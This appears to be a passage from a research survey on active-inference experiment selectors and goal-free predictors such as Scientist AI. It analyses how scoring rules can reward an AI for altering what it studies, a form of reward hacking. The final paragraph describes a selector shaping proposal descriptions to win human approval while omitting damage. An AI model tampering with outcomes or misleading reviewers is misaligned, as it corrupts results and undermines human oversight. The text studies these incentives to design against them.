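If an experiment selector keeps its beliefs separate from its targets, it can alter the sample while its beliefs still follow the evidence. Bruineberg and colleagues would resist this separation, because they treat perception and action as parts of a single process in which an organism gets ready to act. They also reject Hohwy's view that perception and action have opposite directions of fit.

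Their argument concerns organisms and rests on philosophical reasoning and everyday cases, not on a model of someone choosing experiments. The body stays at about 37 °C because the enzymes that regulate metabolism work best at that temperature. They add that if the body kept its temperature at 38 °C while its enzymes needed 37 °C, the mismatch would be harmful over time, so even an organism's target can be wrong. An experiment selector has no comparable reason to defend an old forecast about a sample. Someone who needs the sample to be clean has a reason to sterilise it, but that need is irrelevant to finding out whether it was contaminated.

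### Predictors without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals for how the world should be. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and weighs them by Bayes' rule, and another uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers hope it could speed up research without the dangers of AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

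By their definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. They do not count a classifier as goal-directed if its training objective is log likelihood, but they do if the objective artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

The contaminated sample shows that this definition must be applied with care. A selector rewarded for forecasting the later state uses the same logarithmic score as the classifier and treats clean and contaminated alike. But it can gain by acting on the sample, because predictable outcomes score better. The classifier has no such incentive because it learns from examples it can't change. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable.

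Their remedy is to train the system on a fixed dataset, with an objective that does not depend on anything the system does in the world. If the data are records of past samples, the system can improve its score only by improving its model, not by sterilising anything.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal requirement called consequence invariance. Nothing in the training process may reward, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its predictions. Developers may add results observed after release to the data for a later training run, but they may not feed them back into the current run or choose between versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release.

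The sample shows why this last rule is needed. Suppose a developer tries two selectors, one that tests samples and one that sterilises them, and keeps whichever forecasts the later state more accurately. The sterilising selector is right 100% of the time and the testing selector 80%, so the developer keeps the one that interferes. This happens even if neither selector's formula rewarded interference.

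LawZero presents *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and the most by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting both numbers to be small, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem covers only harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones, which excludes a selector that needlessly sterilises a sample. It also doesn't cover systems that use the predictor to help choose actions, so it has little bearing on experiment selectors.

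A predictor can also alter a sample without touching it. Suppose a technician puts samples forecast to be clean in a sterile cabinet and leaves the others next to contaminated ones. Whichever forecast the predictor gives will tend to come true. Researchers call this performative prediction. A system rewarded for being right could then have several correct answers to choose from, each with different effects.

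In *The Scientist AI*, the nonprofit LawZero's non-technical overview of the system it is developing, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose training the predictor only on questions that suppose it has already given a particular answer, such as "If you gave this sample an 80% chance of being clean, how likely would it be to be clean?" The predictor then gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effects. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

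The 2025 paper has a simpler version, in which the system predicts what would happen if its output had no influence on anything. This removes the system's influence on its own score, but the forecasts would be misleading in the technician's laboratory, because the technician reads the output and moves the samples.

### Proposing experiments without running them

Bengio and colleagues (2025) also propose using Scientist AI to design experiments. The system uses the existing data to form a probability distribution over theories. A separate generator then proposes experiments, favouring those with high expected information gain about the theories. Humans carry out the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

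There are too many possible experiments to score each one exactly, so the proposal is to train a neural network to estimate the gain. To create a training example, the program picks an experiment, then a theory, then a result the experiment might produce if the theory were true. It divides the result's probability under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. For the 80% test with even odds, this gives 0.68 bits when the reading is right and −1.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.278 bits. If the selector sterilises the sample first, the reading is equally probable whether or not the sample was originally contaminated, so the logarithm is always zero.

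That calculation assumes the theories are about the original state. Theories about laws of nature always meet this condition, since experiments don't change those laws, but a theory about a particular sample may not. If "the sample is contaminated" refers to its state when the reading is taken, the network will learn that randomising a well-understood sample gains 0.278 bits. A generator that chose between randomising and a plain test in proportion to their gains would propose randomising 96% of the time.

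Bengio and colleagues foresee a related problem, in which a system that designs experiments tampers with the sources of its information gain. They suggest excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope and treating the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world. This would rule out plans to alter the system's code, but it might not rule out randomising a sample, which is an ordinary laboratory procedure. They also want another instance of Scientist AI to screen experiments for danger, but randomising one sample is harmless and would probably pass. The people running the experiment might notice that the randomisation is pointless, but it would be safer to define the unknown so that the generator never has a reason to propose it.

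In LawZero's overview, by contrast, Fornasiere and colleagues write that Scientist AI doesn't perform experiments and has no drive to understand anything beyond what it can work out from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and doesn't look for an experiment to tell them apart. This is compatible with the 2025 proposal if the separate generator and the humans who use it do the searching for information. But the overview adds that users have no way to give the system a drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world.

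That may be true of the predictor alone, but it is hard to defend once the predictor is in use. A user can ask how likely the test is to read "contaminated" for a contaminated sample and for a clean one. The answers, 80% and 20%, are all the user needs to calculate the 0.278 bits. Someone who writes a program to ask these questions about every available experiment and run the one with the highest score has built an experiment selector around a predictor that has no goals. The 2025 paper acknowledges that users could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it.

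An honest predictor does not determine which score the user's program calculates. If the program selects the experiment that leaves the least uncertainty about the sample, it will request the probability that the sample is clean after sterilisation. The predictor will correctly return a probability of 1, and the program will sterilise the sample.

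## Experiment selectors that plan several steps ahead

A selector gains no information from adding bacteria to a dish until it heats the dish and runs a test, so a selector that scored each action separately would assign no value to adding them. How far ahead a selector plans therefore affects whether it will change its surroundings to learn.

### Building a better test

Suppose a selector has two rounds to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It can run the 80% test in both rounds, or use the first round to build an instrument that gives it a 99% test in the second. The numbers in this example and its variations are invented, and the results are calculated from them. The table shows the expected information gain in bits.

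| Plan | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test twice | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.46 |
| Build, then test | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A one-step selector runs the test because the test offers 0.278 bits immediately and building the instrument offers none. It would never build the instrument, however many rounds it had, because another test always provides at least a little information. It would need ten 80% tests to learn as much as it would from one 99% test.

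A selector that adds up the information from both rounds builds the new test first, which is the better plan as long as that test is right more than about 88% of the time. The selector should accept a high risk of failure. If building works only 30% of the time, and the selector otherwise falls back on the 80% test, the plan still yields 0.47 bits.

Building the instrument is a form of niche construction, because the selector changes its surroundings and so changes what it will later observe. Unlike propping a gate open, though, it doesn't make those observations easier to predict. If both answers are equally likely, the 99% test shows "yes" half the time, just like the 80% test. Its readings are more useful because they depend more strongly on the answer. The instrument also doesn't change the answer, whereas sterilising a sample changes whether it is contaminated.

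The calculation uses only the accuracy of the two tests, so it gives the same value to any lasting change that improves later readings, whether or not anybody wants it. Suppose the question is whether a rare bird nested in a wood last spring. Searching for old nests gives the right answer 80% of the time, or 99% of the time if the selector has the undergrowth cleared first. Clearing it and then searching scores 0.92 bits, the same as building the instrument. Fixing the question in advance doesn't help, because clearing the undergrowth can't change whether the bird nested there last spring.

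The value of the change also grows with the number of questions. If the selector gets a new question about the wood in every round, clearing the undergrowth adds 0.64 bits in each later round. A designer might subtract 5 bits from the score for clearing it, which would stop a selector that plans for eight later questions but not one that plans for nine. Subtracting 0.65 bits for every round in which the undergrowth is missing would work over any number of rounds, because the penalty always exceeds the gain.

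### Plans that depend on results

Most active inference agents compare such plans by scoring fixed sequences of actions one by one. This is enough for the build-or-test example, since building gives no result that the selector could respond to.

Scoring fixed sequences of experiments is not enough when the best second experiment depends on the result of the first. Suppose the selector is choosing experiments to determine whether a strain of bacteria is resistant to a drug. The strain belongs to one of three equally likely types, and each type has its own assay, which is 99% reliable for that type and useless for the others. The selector can use the first of two rounds to identify the type. The sequence "find the type, then run assay A" is informative only a third of the time, so it scores 0.31 bits, as do the sequences with assays B and C. All three score lower than running a general 80%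 reliable test twice, which scores 0.46 bits. The plan "find the type, then run the matching assay" scores 0.92 bits, but the selector doesn't evaluate it because it is not a fixed sequence.

Friston and colleagues designed Sophisticated Inference to find plans of this kind. The name comes from economics, where "sophistication" means having beliefs about beliefs. The agent works out what it would believe after each possible result, and what it would then do. In simplified notation, the score of an action *a* for an agent with belief *b* is

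G(a, b) = g(a, b) + Σ p(o | a, b) Σ P(a′ | b′) G(a′, b′)

- g(a, b) is the expected free energy of the next step alone.
- The first sum runs over the possible results *o* of the action, each weighted by its probability.
- *b′* is the belief that the agent would hold after seeing *o*, which it calculates by Bayes' rule.
- The second sum runs over the actions *a′* that the agent could take next, each weighted by the probability that it would choose it (proportional, as for policies, to 2 to the power −G).

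The formula contains G on both sides, so the agent applies it again to each later action until it reaches its planning horizon. The calculation forms a tree that branches at every action and every result. Friston and colleagues compare the formula to the Bellman equation, a standard planning tool that works backwards from future rewards. Unlike the Bellman equation, which assigns values to states of the world, Sophisticated Inference scores actions from states of belief, so the scores can include the value of what the agent would learn.

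If the agent always chose the best action at each point in the tree, finding out the type would score the full 0.92 bits. But the formula averages over every action the agent might take. If the three assays are the only options in the second round, the agent expects to choose the right one 49% of the time, and the plan's value falls to 0.45 bits. Multiplying G by a large precision factor removes most of this loss, because the agent then expects to choose the best action almost every time.

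The tree also grows quickly. Ten experiments with two possible results each give 1,000 fixed sequences of three experiments but 8,000 branches. Friston and colleagues reduce the work by ignoring actions and results with a probability below 1/16. This suits their mazes, where the rat has four or five moves, but it would be risky in a laboratory. A selector with 20 equally promising experiments would give each a probability of 1/20 and ignore them all. It would also never plan for a result with that probability, however important.

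Planning further ahead helps only if the horizon is long enough to include the benefit. A rat that already knew which squares of a maze were dangerous got stuck behind a barrier when it planned three moves ahead, but took the shortest route to its goal when it planned four. Similarly, a selector that plans two rounds ahead won't build an instrument that takes two rounds to finish.

### The same plans without a tree

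Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, argue that a tree is only one way to represent a plan that depends on results. Epistemic priors give the agent a reason to seek information, and it can then infer future states and actions in one joint distribution. If this distribution allows actions to depend on states, it already contains instructions such as "if the type is A, run assay A", which the agent can read off without searching branch by branch.

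They tested this in a small maze with five ordinary locations. One of two locations was the goal, and a cue showed which, but visiting the cue sent the agent to a random location. The agent also had a control knob. At the highest setting its moves always worked, and at lower settings a move could drop it into a safe exit worth 0.33 points. Reaching the correct goal with the knob at its highest setting earned 1 point, and the wrong goal lost 1 point. To do well, the agent had to visit the cue and then choose a move that suited both the goal and its new location.

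Each method planned three steps ahead, planned again after every move, and played 100 episodes.

| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal |
|---|---|---|
| No epistemic priors, ordinary inference | 0% | 0% |
| No epistemic priors, with a correction for random events | 0% | 44% |
| Epistemic priors, actions can depend on future states | 100% | 98% |
| Epistemic priors, actions cannot depend on future states | 100% | 1% |
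| Expected free energy of fixed sequences | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 95% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Its agent had the same reason to seek information as the agent in the third row and visited the cue just as often, but almost never reached the goal. Replanning after each move did not make up for the missing dependence. The difference between 98% and 95% is too small to favour either of the two successful methods.

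Nuijten and de Vries built this maze to separate the two ingredients, so the results show that both can matter but not how often they do. They don't claim that their method is faster than a tree search. The choice between the two methods also has little effect on which changes an experiment selector will value. If both methods represent the plan "clear the undergrowth, then search" and score it by the same information gain, both will choose it.

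### Systems that choose experiments by active inference

Working systems have mostly used short plans. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes a framework for online experiments that adapt to each participant's answers. The program plans only one item ahead. It scores each available question, task or treatment by its expected information gain plus an optional utility for preferred outcomes, then presents the item with the highest score, updates its beliefs and repeats.

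Their first study measured how much people knew about a subject by asking each of them up to 15 trivia questions. The program started with no information about how hard the questions were, and stopped when the best remaining question was expected to provide less than about 0.06 bits of information. It asked 200 participants an average of 9.9 questions each.

Gautheron and colleagues also ran the program on existing data from people who had answered all 15 questions, to see what the missing questions would have added. It used 9.6 questions on average and kept 96% of the information about each person's knowledge, about 1.10 of 1.14 bits. The same number of randomly chosen questions gave less information. The program had no preferences in this study, so it was doing ordinary Bayesian experimental design. The result is good evidence for choosing questions by information gain, but it doesn't show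 that active inference adds anything.

The second study did use preferences. It aimed to find the trivia question that best separated people with a college education from those without. The program could ask each person only five questions, and its preferences mildly favored correct answers from college-educated people and wrong answers from the others. Gautheron and colleagues simulated the procedure 300 times using complete answers from another 200 people. The program identified the best question up to three times as often as a design that asked every question equally often.

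It also matched and sometimes beat Thompson sampling, a common method that chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. The program's success depended on the strength of the preference, which the experimenter had to choose. Gautheron and colleagues caution against generalising from a single set of questions, though they report further simulations in which active inference also did well.

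The questions in these studies could tire a participant, but the program's model treats each person's knowledge and education as fixed, so it cannot score a question higher for changing them. Clinical trials, another suggested use, would be different because a drug is supposed to change the patient, and a preference for recovery would rightly favour drugs that do.

They acknowledge that looking one step ahead is generally worse than planning, and that their stopping rule can end an experiment too early, because several questions together may be worth asking when the next one alone is not. In the build-or-test example, which is an extreme case, a selector with this rule would stop once none of its tests met the threshold, even if building a better instrument would have been worthwhile.

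Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, simulate an agent that works out the rule of a game. It faces three coloured balls but can look at only one at a time. It can also choose a colour and then learn whether it chose correctly. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball has the correct colour. If the centre ball is red, for instance, the answer is the colour of the ball on the left. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules of this form and knows everything else about the game.

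The agent's score includes the expected information gain about the rule, the balls' colours and the model's parameters. At first the agent has no preference for being correct, so it guesses freely and learns from its mistakes. During this stage, it scores information about the rule only for its next action, because scoring a longer sequence would require updating the model at each imagined step. When the odds in favour of one rule pass about nine million to one, the agent adopts that rule, starts to prefer correct answers and plans two steps ahead.

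This agent still prepares for later choices, in a way. Looking at a ball makes the result of a later guess more informative, although looking alone teaches the agent nothing about the rule. A one-step selector that scored only information about the rule would therefore not look. The agent looks because its score also rewards learning the colours. This extra reward partly substitutes for planning, but a reward of this kind would not lead the agent to build an instrument.

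Over 64 simulated games, the agent found the rule after 19.4 rounds on average. Without information gain about rules and parameters, it took 28.5 rounds. With no information gain at all, it failed to find the rule in about half of the games. The comparison removed the terms for rules and parameters together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new term for rules. In one game, the agent adopted the wrong rule after only six rounds. At odds of nine million to one, even one such error in 64 games would be very unlikely, which suggests that the agent's confidence was badly calibrated.

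The agent can move its gaze and register its guesses, but it cannot change a ball's colour during a round or alter the rule. The simulation therefore does not test whether such an agent would interfere with what it studies.

Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, proposes a far more ambitious system, which he has not built or tested. It would simulate possible interventions, keep a record of competing hypotheses and check them by formal proof, computer simulation or physical experiment. In the background, "exploration engines" would rank open questions by their promise and cost, and propose both quick experiments and long research campaigns.

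Changing the thing studied is central to this proposal. Duraisamy argues that discovery depends on learning what happens when someone deliberately disturbs a system, and that observation alone cannot show this. Long campaigns would also give the experiment selector many chances to propose better instruments and other lasting changes.

He wants human judgment to be a permanent part of the system, mainly because results are ambiguous. A failed chemical synthesis may mean that the reaction is impossible, that the model is wrong or that the equipment needs calibrating. This is a good reason to have people help interpret experiments, but it doesn't settle which preparations they should approve beforehand.

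### What each restriction removes and costs

A designer who wants a useful selector without unwanted changes can restrict its actions, its planning or its score. These restrictions solve different problems.

| Design choice | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of experiments | Any action that nobody has listed | Useful experiments and instruments that nobody thought of |
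| One-step scoring | The reward for actions that only pay off later | Half the information in the build-or-test example |
| Target variable fixed before action | The reward for sterilising or randomising a sample to make the score look better | Someone must restate the question when the current state is what matters |
| No preferences over results | The reward for producing a favoured result | The selector can't favour treatments that help people |
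| Human approval of preparatory work | Lasting changes that a reviewer recognises and rejects | Delay, and the reviewer's time |

A fixed menu is the easiest restriction to check, and both the trivia studies and the game with the balls had one. But a loosely defined item can still permit harm, as when "prepare the site" could include clearing the undergrowth. Items that are harmless individually can also be harmful in sequence, so if the selector plans ahead, someone has to check combinations as well as single items.

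One-step scoring removes the incentive to build or clear, but the selector can still pick a damaging action if it yields information immediately, such as a test that destroys the sample. Programmers can also accidentally defeat the restriction by defining "clear the undergrowth and search" as one action.

Fixing the target takes little effort and prevents the selector from scoring well by changing the answer. It should be standard for questions about a particular sample, even when the selector plans only one step ahead. But it does not prevent changes that make the original answer easier to find, as the nesting bird example shows.

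Removing a selector's preferences over results removes one incentive to rig an experiment. But unless the designer penalises damage separately, the selector will choose a more damaging experiment for even a little more information, however great the damage. Penalties like this need not favour one answer over another. Gautheron and colleagues, for example, show how to penalise questions that take people a long time to answer, whatever the answer is.

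Human approval is the only one of the five that lets someone distinguish a wanted instrument from an unwanted clearing while keeping the benefit of planning. Suppose the selector has three rounds, and approval to build takes one of them. The selector can run the 80% test while it waits, then build, then run the 99% test. This gives 0.93 bits, compared with 0.98 if it could build immediately and 0.59 if it could never build. The delay loses only 0.05 bits here, but it would rule out building if there were only two rounds.

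The reviewer must know what the preparation will change, but the selector may not supply this information if its model covers only the accuracy of the later test. If a planning selector's model includes the reviewer, a description that makes approval more likely has value for the same reason that building does, even if the description leaves out the damage. The designer can remove this incentive by having the selector score each proposal as if approval were certain and having someone else describe the proposal to the reviewer.
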